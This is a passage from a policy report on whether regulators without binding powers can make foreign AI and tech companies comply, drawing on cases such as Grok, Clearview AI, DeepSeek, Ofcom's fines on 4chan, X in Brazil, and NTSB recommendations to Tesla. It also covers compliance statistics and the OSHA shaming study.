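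Otherwise the changes mostly applied everywhere, which helped regulators with few powers. Canada and Japan got the same January safeguards as countries that could impose fines or block access. But they could not easily get anything more. The companies refused the Canadian suspension, for example. Indonesia and Malaysia cut Grok off without needing the companies' agreement. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after saying X had added the safeguards it wanted. Indonesia restored it conditionally on 1 February, after X sent a letter listing the steps it had taken.

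The two governments therefore suspended Grok for 22 and 12 days, and lifted the suspensions after receiving assurances that were probably weaker than the independent audit xAI later promised Canada. A national block also has the same weakness as Clearview's departure. It stops people in Malaysia from using Grok, but a user in another country could still have edited a photograph of a Malaysian woman, which only xAI could have prevented.

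### Ten developers and the Information Commissioner

In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten developers of large AI models had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO can issue orders and fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it got these changes and promises through talks with the companies.

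The talks had a fairly long history. In December 2024, Almond (2024), an ICO director, complained of "a serious lack of transparency" about training data in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*. The ICO's June 2025 strategy then made the development of large AI models one of three priorities (Mondaq, *UK Information Commissioner's Office launches AI and biometrics strategy*). The announcement came sixteen months later.

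The companies agreed to be more open, to make it easier for people to use their legal rights, and to assess their safeguards more rigorously, according to SC Media UK. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes their data at each stage of building a model. Apple said its privacy documents would give more detail about the purposes of its training data and the filters that exclude some of it.

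Canada's privacy regulator cannot issue orders, but it got similar commitments from OpenAI, along with deadlines and quarterly reports. Judging by the published descriptions, the Canadian commitments look more specific than the British ones, though they cover only one company and took three years to obtain. None of the reported changes in either country required a developer to stop copying personal information from websites.

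Two regulators with very different powers got broadly similar results by negotiating, which supports the persuasion view more than anything else in the three comparisons. The Chinese company DeepSeek is also on the British list, even though in January 2025 it had told Italy's privacy regulator that European law did not apply to it, and Italy had responded by restricting its service.

This comparison calls for caution. Neither regulator relied on persuasion alone, because binding powers were in the background of every conversation, the ICO's in Britain and the three provinces' in Canada. All ten developers also have to consider European regulators, who care about many of the same things, so a rewritten privacy policy may address several regulators' concerns at once. OpenAI appears in both cases, so some of the same improvements may be counted as successes in both countries.

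The regulators were also applying different laws. British law allows a company to use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the harm to the people concerned, which is why Apple's documents include an assessment of its interests. The ICO could accept a well-argued document, whereas British Columbia and Alberta insisted on consent. Because the ICO was asking for less, one would expect a high rate of agreement.

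Politics may have softened the ICO's approach further. Two ministers wrote to it in January asking for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation", according to its response published in May (ICO, 2026). In October it conceded that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with data protection law. Although it had the power to order ten companies to comply, it said it was raising the limits of the law with the government, in effect asking whether the rules should change. Canada's ministers are moving in the same direction with Bill C-36.

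The list also leaves out the hardest case, X and xAI, because, according to Privacy Laws & Business, the ICO was already investigating them. Counting only the companies still in friendly talks would make talks look more effective than they are.

Italy had taken a much harder approach with OpenAI. On 31 March 2023 its privacy regulator announced an order that stopped the company from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The regulator then listed conditions for restoring the service. OpenAI published more information about its training data, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data and asked users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after the order. Canada's federal office also opened a case that April and took three years to settle it.

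This episode is the best support for the powers view, but it isn't conclusive, because the leverage view can explain it too. Italy has close to 60 million people, and OpenAI had reason to fear that the rest of the European Union would follow. Italy also settled for explanations and an objection form. OpenAI kept the model it had trained on Italians' data and went on collecting data from the web. The order made the company act much faster, but it achieved no more than the Canadian recommendations did on the costly question of where training data comes from.

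The table covers the three comparisons. Its last column shows how long each body's action took to have an effect or, if it has had none, how long the dispute has lasted.

| Body | Power | What it asked | What the company did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clearview AI** | | | | |
| Canada's Privacy Commissioner | Recommend | Leave Canada, stop collecting faces there, delete them | Had already left; refused the rest | Left within months of the investigation opening |
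| British Columbia | Order | Much the same | Went to court; kept collecting | 4 years 2 months from order to appeal ruling |
| Alberta | Order | Much the same | Went to court; won a constitutional point | 3 years 5 months from order to ruling |
| Illinois courts | Damages and orders, at home | Stop using residents' faces without consent | Agreed to limit collection and searches | During the litigation |
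| Italy, Greece, France, Netherlands | Order and fine | €90.5 million in fines; stop and delete | Rejected the Dutch fine as unenforceable; no payment announced by October 2025 | Fines date from 2022 to 2024 |
| Britain's ICO | Order and fine | £7.5 million; stop and delete | Appealed | 4 years 5 months from fine to latest hearing |
| **Grok** | | | | |
| Ofcom | Fine; ask a court to block | An explanation by 9 January 2026 | Made changes on 8 and 14 January | 3 and 9 days after first contact, cause unclear |
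| European Commission | Order and fine | Keep documents; later a formal investigation | Same changes | First step came on the day of the first change |
| California | Sue at home | Stop, in a letter of 16 January | Same changes, already in place | Letter came 2 days after the second change |
| Japan | Request | Improvements | Same changes | Request public 2 days after the second change |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Block | Better safeguards | Gave assurances | Blocks lasted 22 and 12 days |
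| Canada's Privacy Commissioner | Recommend | Suspend the image tool; four smaller measures | Refused the suspension, accepted the rest | 5 months from opening the case to findings |
| **Training data** | | | | |
| Italy | Order and fine | Stop using Italians' data until conditions were met | OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT, then added notices and an objection form | 4 weeks |
| Britain's ICO | Order and fine, neither used in the talks | More openness, easier use of rights, better safeguards | Ten developers made or promised changes | 16 months from its strategy |
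| Canada's Privacy Commissioner, with three provinces | Recommend; the provinces could order | Consent, less collection, more openness | OpenAI filtered data and improved notices; did not stop collecting | 3 years |

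## Binding orders against companies with no local presence

Several other companies besides Clearview AI have left foreign fines unpaid. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a service up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and it has used this power mainly against small sites run from abroad. Griffiths (2026), who heads Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee in October that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of that amount.

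If a company has no British assets to seize, Ofcom must find out who owns the site and where the money is, often with help from foreign police and private investigators. It must then serve papers on a named person and persuade a foreign court to recognise a British judgment. Some sites have deliberately incorporated in places where company registers disclose little. A 2019 international convention helps countries enforce each other's civil judgments, but it excludes administrative matters, and Katten doubts that turning a fine into an ordinary debt would avoid that exclusion.

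The share of fines left unpaid exaggerates Ofcom's weakness, because Ofcom fines providers that have already resisted. Early in 2026, Ofcom counted age checks on nearly 80% of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain, which earn money from British visitors. Ofcom (2026) announced in September that one provider had introduced the checks as it received a £730,000 fine. Larger companies tend to fight in British courts instead of ignoring the regulator. Meta, X and TikTok lost a challenge to Ofcom's demands for content moderation data, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

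### 4chan's fines

The anonymous forum 4chan has resisted most vocally. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records that the regulator demanded the site's assessment of the risk of illegal content in April 2025, received no reply, and that October fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring this request and another about its revenue. A further penalty of £100 a day then accrued until it reached its £6,000 maximum.

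In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan a further £520,000, including £450,000 for not using age checks to keep children away from pornography. It gave 4chan two weeks to comply before new daily penalties began, which could add up to £48,000. City AM's *Here's a picture of a hamster* reported that 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a giant hamster. He sent another in July when Ofcom asked for payment again.

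In August 2025, 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had also asked a US federal court in Washington to declare, in effect, that the Act was unenforceable against them, according to Covington's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025). Ofcom replied that it was part of the British state and immune from such suits. The forums relied on an exception for commercial activity, arguing that Ofcom was doing a private company's work because only private parties can lawfully moderate content in the United States.

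Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed 4chan and Kiwi Farms' case against Ofcom on 15 September 2026 because he considered Ofcom's conduct regulatory, not commercial. He wrote that the forums wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", according to Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*.

Judge Contreras left open whether Ofcom could collect the fines, but his remarks were discouraging. He pointed out that the forums could try to rely on the Constitution or on the old rule about foreign penalties from *Huntington*. Byrne (2026) quotes him at length in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. In October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told members of Parliament that if foreign courts obstructed collection, Ofcom would at some point have to accept "that we won't be able to recover that money".

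Byrne calls this a defeat for Ofcom, though he lost the lawsuit. The fines are unpaid, but Ofcom can ask an English court to order internet providers to block the site, because 4chan is still breaking the Act. Byrne says his client has already "priced that in". He also says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. If that is roughly right, most of the others either complied or kept quiet, but he doesn't say how many did each.

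### The forum that blocked British visitors

A site can also escape a court-ordered block by partly complying. Ofcom's first investigation under the Act concerned a suicide forum run from the United States, which a British charity links to more than 130 deaths in Britain. The forum used a geoblock to restrict visitors with British internet addresses. But the European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the charity Samaritans found a copy of the site that people in Britain could still open, and that registered users could still log in.

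In May 2026 Ofcom fined the provider £950,000 and prepared to ask a court to block the service. The provider then stopped British users from logging in, which left Ofcom with no grounds for the application. A court can order a block only while a service is still breaking the law, and an unpaid fine is not enough. Ofcom announced in *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026) that it had exhausted every legal route under the Act. People who disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN) can still log in.

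The binding order has stopped most people in Britain from opening the forum. Other protections came without an order. The major search engines removed their links to the forum after the investigation, and Ofcom wrote to internet providers to confirm that its rules on treating all traffic equally did not stop them from filtering suicide material. A regulator with no binding powers could have written a similar letter.

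Griffiths has suggested letting courts block a site over an unpaid fine, or in advance in case the site removes its geoblock. He also wants to make temporary blocks easier to get before an investigation ends. These changes would close the gap, but Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, objects to giving Ofcom "a litigation-proof cudgel". He argues that companies and their users must be able to know in advance what the law requires.

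### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, days after its chatbot became popular worldwide. DeepSeek replied that European privacy law did not apply to it, that it had not entered the Italian market, and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores. Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that officials found the app gone but the website still accessible. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was serving Italians and had to comply with European law. That included appointing a representative in the European Union, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*.

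The Garante then ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. It called this a block, but the order depended on the company to comply, so a company that ignored it could leave its website open.

A complete block would also have left the model available in Italy, because DeepSeek had made it free to download, as datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* points out. Anyone there could run a copy on their own machine or use one hosted by another company. This mattered fairly little for the Garante's purposes, since one of its concerns was that DeepSeek stored users' data in China, and a copy running on an Italian computer sends nothing there. But a block would do almost nothing about a danger in the model itself, such as giving users help with making weapons, because no authority can recall the copies.

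DeepSeek treated South Korea differently. In February 2025 it appointed a local agent and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. It suspended new downloads on 15 February, as the Korean privacy regulator had recommended, although existing users kept access. In April the regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts to another Chinese company without consent. It recommended that DeepSeek have this material deleted and publish a privacy policy in Korean. The app returned to Korean stores on 28 April.

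A Korean recommendation of this kind has more force than a Canadian one, so this is weaker evidence for recommendations than it looks. A company that accepts one is in the same legal position as a company that has received an order, and the regulator could have fined DeepSeek if it had refused. It is hard to say why DeepSeek cooperated in Seoul and not in Rome. The Garante's order can't have provoked the refusal, because it came after DeepSeek had denied that the law applied. DeepSeek has since become more cooperative in Europe too. In January 2026 Italy's competition authority closed a case about the chatbot's false answers after the company made binding commitments to warn users better, and by October DeepSeek was on the ICO's list of cooperating developers.

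### X in Brazil

Brazil forced X, a large American company, to give in within six weeks. In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered X to block accounts that he was investigating for spreading falsehoods and attacking the country's democracy. X called the orders censorship and refused, while daily fines mounted. On 17 August it closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. The service stayed online for its millions of Brazilian users, but X had no one in the country for the court to pursue.

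Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new representative. When it did not, he ordered a nationwide block on 30 August, and the telecoms regulator passed the order to internet providers. He also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000, for anyone who used a VPN to get round the block. To secure X's unpaid fines, he froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet service also controlled by X's owner, Elon Musk. Starlink at first refused to block X for its own customers but backed down within days.

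On 13 September Moraes had about 18 million reais ($3.3 million) transferred from the two companies' bank accounts to the Brazilian treasury. A week later X named a representative. It blocked the user accounts at issue and paid the remaining fines, and Moraes let it return on 8 October.

X had put up with orders and fines for months before the block, so the block probably made it comply. Brazil was one of its bigger markets, and rivals such as Bluesky were gaining millions of Brazilian users. The American video site Rumble had less to lose. Moraes blocked it in February 2025 because it had no representative in Brazil. Rumble was already suing him in Florida and did not give in.

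### What each lever needs

Governments often start by requiring foreign companies to appoint a local representative. This gives a court someone to serve papers on and, in some countries, someone to punish. But a company can ignore the requirement, as DeepSeek did in Italy, or withdraw its representative, as X did in Brazil. The government then needs another sanction.

A state can block a service on its networks if it has authority over internet providers, as nearly every state does, and if the service has a stable address. X briefly came back for some Brazilians in September 2024 when it changed how it routed its traffic. Removal from app stores depends mainly on Apple and Google, which have offices almost everywhere. It stops new downloads but leaves the website and the copies already on people's phones in place.

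Ofcom can apply to a court to cut off a site's income in Britain by ordering payment firms or advertisers to withdraw their services. This works only if the company earns money in the country through firms that the court can reach. Such an order would hurt xAI, which has paying Canadian subscribers, much more than it would hurt a free forum.

To seize assets, a court must first find them, and the Brazilian court did so by treating Starlink and X as one group. Other courts would be reluctant to do the same. In 2018 Ontario's appeal court refused to let Ecuadorian villagers collect a judgment against the American oil company Chevron from its Canadian subsidiary, because the two were separate companies.

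Even if a company avoids paying fines, its executives may be arrested when they travel. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris in August 2024. The next month Telegram said it would give the authorities users' phone numbers and internet addresses in response to valid legal requests. Such an arrest requires a suspected crime, so refusing a regulator's recommendation is not enough. In Britain, prosecutors cannot bring criminal proceedings against a company once Ofcom has fined it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

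A recommendation-only body can take its findings to someone who has these powers.

| Lever | Who can use it | What a recommendation-only body could do |
|---|---|---|
| Local representative | Legislature, then courts | Ask the company to appoint one; ask for a law |
| Network block | Courts, ministries or telecoms regulators | Pass on its findings; ask providers to filter the service, where the law lets them |
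| App-store removal | Apple and Google, by choice or under an order | Report the app and ask for its removal |
| Payment and advertising cut-off | Payment firms and advertisers, by choice or under an order | Publish its findings and write to them |
| Asset seizure | Courts, once there is a debt | Support a private claim for damages |
| Arrest | Police and prosecutors | Refer evidence of a crime |

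App stores, search engines and payment firms are probably the most promising targets, because they can act without an order and usually care about their reputation in the country. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content after DeepSeek ignored her request to withdraw it from German stores. European law required the two companies to consider her report but not to agree with it. In January 2026, American senators asked the same companies to remove X and Grok, also without success.

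Canada's Privacy Commissioner could not get internet providers to block a service just by asking them, because Canadian telecoms law bars them from interfering with content unless the telecoms regulator approves or a court orders it.

### When the company withdraws

These measures work only if the company wants to stay in the country. Canada's Online News Act, which Parliament passed in June 2023, required the largest platforms to negotiate payments to news publishers. Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August, months before the law took effect. This was legal because a platform that carries no news owes nothing under the act. Researchers at McGill University and the University of Toronto estimated a year later that Canadian news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two platforms. The block was still in place at the end of 2025.

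Google considered leaving too but agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year, well below the C$172 million the government had estimated. A search engine is much worse without news, but Facebook users barely seemed to miss it. The same binding law therefore led Google to pay and Meta to withdraw news, as the leverage view would predict.

### When the home government intervenes

A company under foreign pressure can also ask its own government for help. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries that imposed digital taxes or fines on American companies. Canada had planned to start collecting a 3% tax on large technology firms' digital revenue on 30 June. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June, and two days later Canada dropped the tax.

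Brazil did not back down when Trump announced 50% tariffs on its goods in July 2025, citing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and court orders against American social media companies. Trump's government also imposed financial sanctions on Moraes, but Brazil's Supreme Court still convicted Bolsonaro that September. The United States exempted coffee and beef from the extra tariffs in November and lifted the sanctions in December. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the tariffs did not authorise them. Canada sends about three quarters of its exports to the United States and Brazil roughly an eighth, which probably explains much of the difference in their responses.

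The American government also barred five Europeans from entering the country in December 2025 for allegedly promoting censorship. One was the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which estimated how many sexualised images Grok had made. The Federal Trade Commission has warned companies against complying with foreign censorship rules and named the Online Safety Act, according to Burges Salmon's *4chan challenges Ofcom's jurisdiction under the UK's Online Safety Act*. An American company that obeys Ofcom might therefore get into trouble at home.

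Either of two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act or the HOMEFRONT Act, would let Americans sue foreign regulators over their orders by removing the immunity that defeated 4chan's lawsuit, according to *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), which quotes Byrne. Congress had passed neither by late October 2026. Canada's Privacy Commissioner might be harder to sue under such a law than a regulator that issues orders, such as Ofcom or the commission that would replace him under Bill C-36.

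## How often recommendations are followed, and what publicity adds

Most of the companies described so far attracted attention because they refused. Several of the refusals came from businesses controlled by Elon Musk, so they may reflect him more than companies in general. Regulators without binding powers look much more successful in counts that include routine cases. Some report that recipients follow more than 80%, or even 99%, of their recommendations. But most of those recommendations go to public bodies, and the regulator that made them usually decides what counts as following them.

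### The American safety board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents in the United States, and can recommend changes to anyone but cannot order them. According to NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, it has issued more than 15,500 recommendations since 1967, and recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 12,700 it has closed. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives an acceptance rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. These figures vary so little that they are probably running totals, which would hide a bad year.

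The NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable in 2025, according to its *Safety Recommendations*, an 88% success rate. That rate leaves out recommendations that are still open, and closing one usually takes several years, so a company can ignore the NTSB for a long time without lowering the rate.

Many recipients are government agencies, such as the aviation regulator, that can turn the Board's advice into binding rules, so an airline may make a change because it has to. The 82% partly measures how well one part of the American government persuades another, so it is a poor guide to how often a foreign company would follow advice it receives directly.

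The Board normally closes a recommendation as "acceptable" when the recipient has carried it out, but it sometimes accepts less. In 2020 it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, to develop standards for systems that check whether drivers are paying attention, and then to make them compulsory. NHTSA had done neither by 2026. The Board still closed both recommendations as "acceptable", because NHTSA was researching the subject and the Board was replacing them with a new recommendation.

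### Tesla's silence

The 82% figure also excludes the Board's best-known dispute with a technology company. In May 2016 a Tesla driver died in Williston, Florida, while using Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed but relies on the driver to watch the road. Tesla checked drivers' attention by measuring the force they applied to the steering wheel. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected force on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

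In September 2017 the Board recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers stop drivers from using driver-assistance systems in conditions they were not designed for, and find a better way of checking that drivers were paying attention. The other five replied. By February 2020 Tesla had made Autopilot warn inattentive drivers more often, but it had not formally written to the officials who track responses. A Board spokesman told Claims Journal (2020) that month that silence was "not the norm" and that most recipients answer within the prescribed 90 days.

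Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the Board, wrote to Musk on 25 October 2021. She complained that Tesla was letting customers test its "Full Self-Driving" software on public roads without first fixing the design problems behind three fatal crashes (Krisher, 2021, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*).

NHTSA, which can order recalls, had more success getting answers. It had opened its own investigation that August, after Teslas using Autopilot or a related feature had hit parked emergency vehicles in 12 crashes. Tesla sent it a partial response by its deadline, which was three days before Homendy's letter. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over 2 million vehicles, nearly all those it had on American roads. It conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Recalling 2 Million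 US Vehicles Over Autopilot Safeguards* (2023).

The recall gave owners a software update. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that older Teslas lacked adequate hardware for monitoring drivers. He thought NHTSA had settled for the most it could get without arguing for another year. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was good enough.

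This comparison supports the powers view more clearly than most, because the same company ignored one American agency and answered another about the same product. Tesla is also American, so foreign jurisdiction was not a factor. But NHTSA could ask for much less than the Board wanted and still count the result as a success, and the recall came six years after the Board's recommendations. The Board's reports may have helped prompt NHTSA's investigation, in which case the recommendations had some effect even though Tesla never answered them.

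In 2026 the Board still listed its recommendation on monitoring drivers as open. It rated five carmakers' responses acceptable and one unacceptable. It did not name the last carmaker, which is almost certainly Tesla. Even if the Board closed Tesla's case as a failure, the long-run rate would fall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

Ford did not make such systems in 2017, so it never received the recommendations. When it later launched its own, BlueCruise, it allowed hands-free driving only on approved roads and used a camera to watch the driver's eyes, much as the Board had advised other carmakers. The Board's advice may have influenced Ford anyway, or Ford may have had its own reasons.

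A company can also adopt a safeguard that doesn't work well. Two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system killed three people in early 2024. In the first, in San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds before the crash, but the system classed him as attentive because each brief glance reset its timer. A regulator that had recommended an eye-tracking camera would probably have counted Ford as compliant.

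### Ombudsmen and the bodies they oversee

Ombudsmen report some of the highest rates. The European Ombudsman handles complaints about European Union institutions and cannot order them to do anything. It reported that 90% of its proposals in 2014 and 77% in 2018 received a satisfactory response, including both formal recommendations and milder suggestions. Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which covers government departments and the health service in England, puts compliance with its recommendations at around 99%.

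Public bodies answer to a legislature, expect to deal with the ombudsman again and pay any compensation out of public money, so these rates are a poor guide to how a foreign AI developer would behave.

Even public bodies refuse to follow recommendations when the bill is large enough. In March 2024 the British ombudsman found that the government had failed to give women born in the 1950s adequate notice of changes to their state pension age. It proposed compensation of between £1,000 and £2,950 each, which could have cost up to £10.5 billion. The ombudsman doubted that the government would pay, so it asked Parliament to step in. In December 2024 the government apologised but refused to pay compensation. A count of recommendations gives this refusal about the same weight as a refusal to apologise to a single patient.

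Canada's Privacy Commissioner, who does oversee companies, publishes how each complaint ended instead of a single compliance rate. A complaint is "well-founded" if the organisation broke the law, "well-founded and resolved" if it has also fixed the problem, and "well-founded and conditionally resolved" if it has promised to. In an "early resolution", the office settles the matter to the complainant's satisfaction without making a finding.

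To calculate a success rate from these categories, one would have to decide how to count promises. OpenAI's case was "conditionally resolved" in May 2026, six months before the last of its published deadlines. Early resolutions are also hard to interpret, because a company can satisfy a complainant by deleting one person's data and continue treating everyone else as before.

### Complaints against multinational companies

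A better comparison for a foreign developer is a complaints system that deals only with companies and has no power over them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, publishes guidelines on how multinational companies should behave. About fifty governments have agreed to promote them, and each must run an office, the national contact point, that takes complaints. The office can offer to mediate, which companies are free to decline, and can publish a statement at the end.

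The OECD reported that about half of the complaints these offices accepted for further examination between 2011 and 2015 ended in an agreement. The other half includes cases where the company refused to take part and cases where talks broke down. In *Remedy Remains Rare* (2015), OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, examined 250 complaints that communities and campaigners had filed over fifteen years and found that 35 of them, or 14%, had brought the complainants some benefit.

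The two counts are compatible. OECD Watch included complaints the offices had turned away and asked whether anything had improved for the people affected. An agreement to keep talking would be a success in the OECD's count but might not be one in OECD Watch's. The campaigners had an interest in showing that the system works badly, and the OECD in showing that it works, but the difference in definitions probably explains more of the gap.

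Canada has tried to deter refusals by penalizing companies. In January 2014 the Canada Tibet Committee complained about a copper and gold mine in Tibet where a landslide had killed 83 workers the previous year. The operator, China Gold International Resources, was based in Vancouver, but a Chinese state company with about 40% of the shares controlled it. China Gold did not respond to the Canadian contact point's offer to mediate. In April 2015 the Canadian government withdrew the trade support that its diplomats give Canadian companies abroad, the first time it had imposed this penalty.

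The contact point had no more legal power than before, but the government behind it could now withhold diplomatic help, in line with the leverage view. However, a company controlled by a Chinese state company and with a mine in China had little need of Canadian diplomats. Losing their help would worry a company that depends on it to win contracts abroad, but it would matter little to an American AI developer, which can turn to its own government.

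### Promises to the White House

AI companies have mostly made voluntary commitments to governments jointly, before any investigation. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-made images. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept these commitments.

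In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had had the least time, scored lowest, at 13%.

Here, a company "followed" a recommendation if it published evidence of doing what it had promised. A company that protects its models well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, and companies have good reason to keep quiet about security. Scores can also be too high. All but two companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, but many of them do not make models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although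 the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The answers to individual questions are more informative than the average.

| What the companies had promised | Companies that showed they were doing it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses that are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
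| Test models for every type of risk listed | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described its models' abilities, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the American AI safety institute access to their models. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the average score was 17%. Companies therefore did best on promises that required no sacrifice or matched what they already wanted to do.

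Of the two foreign signatories, Canada's Cohere scored 43% and Britain's Stability AI scored 37%. Three American companies, Palantir, Scale AI and Inflection, also scored 37%, so being foreign made no obvious difference. Scores differed much more by membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Its six members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged about 40%. The members are the largest developers, with the most to publish and the most public attention.

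None of this shows how much the White House achieved, because some companies were probably testing their models and reporting the results before they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to explain what they changed. It is similarly unclear whether xAI would have done most of what it accepted in Canada anyway.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, graded seven developers on their safety practices. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, failed. The grades reflect what the institute's reviewers think companies ought to do, not whether companies keep their promises.

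### Why a high rate can mean little

The table puts the main counts side by side.

| Who counted | Out of what | Rate | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Over 12,700 closed recommendations, many to public agencies | 82% | The recipient carried out the recommendation, in the Board's judgement |
| European Ombudsman | Its proposals to EU institutions | 90% in 2014, 77% in 2018 | A satisfactory response |
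| Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman | Its recommendations to public services | About 99% | The body complied |
| OECD | Complaints accepted for examination, 2011–2015 | About 50% | The two sides reached an agreement |
| OECD Watch | 250 complaints filed over 15 years | 14% | Some benefit to the complainants |
| Wang and colleagues | 30 questions for each of 16 companies | 53% | Published evidence |

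The rates are lower for companies than for public bodies, although the definitions of success also differ. Even an accurate rate for companies would be a poor measure of how much harm the recommendations prevent, because it gives every recommendation the same weight.

Suppose a regulator makes 100 recommendations to AI developers. Ninety-five are for small changes, such as clearer privacy notices, and each would prevent one unit of harm. The other five would restrict dangerous products, and each would prevent 60 units. If the developers accept only the 95 small changes, the regulator can report 95% compliance, but it has prevented only 95 of a possible 395 units of harm, or 24%.

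| What happens | Compliance rate | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Developers accept the 95 small items and refuse the five large ones | 95% | 24% |
| The regulator never asks for the five large ones | 100% | 24% |
| Developers accept the small items and one large one | 96% | 39% |
| Developers accept 75 small items and two large ones | 77% | 49% |

The second regulator's recommendations are always followed because it stopped making difficult ones. The last regulator has the lowest compliance rate but has prevented the most harm. If the developers would have made 40 of the small changes anyway, the first regulator can take credit for only 55 units, about 14% of the total.

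Regulators sometimes adjust their requests to what they expect to get. Koopman suspected that NHTSA had done this with Tesla, and Canada's Privacy Commissioner dropped a recommendation about outside apps while negotiating with Facebook in 2009. This can be sensible, because an office that asks for things it can't get may lose its influence over smaller matters. But it raises the acceptance rate, because a recommendation that was never made can't be counted as a refusal, and it hides the regulator's decision not to ask.

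To report its influence honestly, a regulator could say in advance which recommendations it considers most important and publish the results for those separately. In the Grok case, the Commissioner would then report that the main recommendation was refused, whereas a simple count gives 80% compliance.

### Press releases about fines

If companies refuse the costly recommendations, a regulator that cannot issue orders has to rely on publicity to change their minds. The best evidence of how well this works comes from workplace safety in the United States. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) studies a policy that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted in 2009. When OSHA fined an employer more than a set amount, $40,000 in most regions, it generally issued a press release naming the employer and describing the violations.

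The threshold allowed something close to an experiment. Employers fined slightly more than $40,000 are probably much like those fined slightly less, but only those above the threshold are likely to be the subject of a press release. Johnson compared later violations and injuries at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of the fined employers. Where OSHA had issued a press release, these neighbours had fewer injuries, and inspectors found 73% fewer violations there. He calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

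This is strong evidence that publicity can change what companies do, including companies the regulator has never contacted. But a manager who read one of the releases learned that inspectors were working nearby and imposing large fines, and that a local newspaper might print the company's name. Employers just below the threshold had also paid fines, so the study measures what publicity adds to a fine, not what it would do without one.

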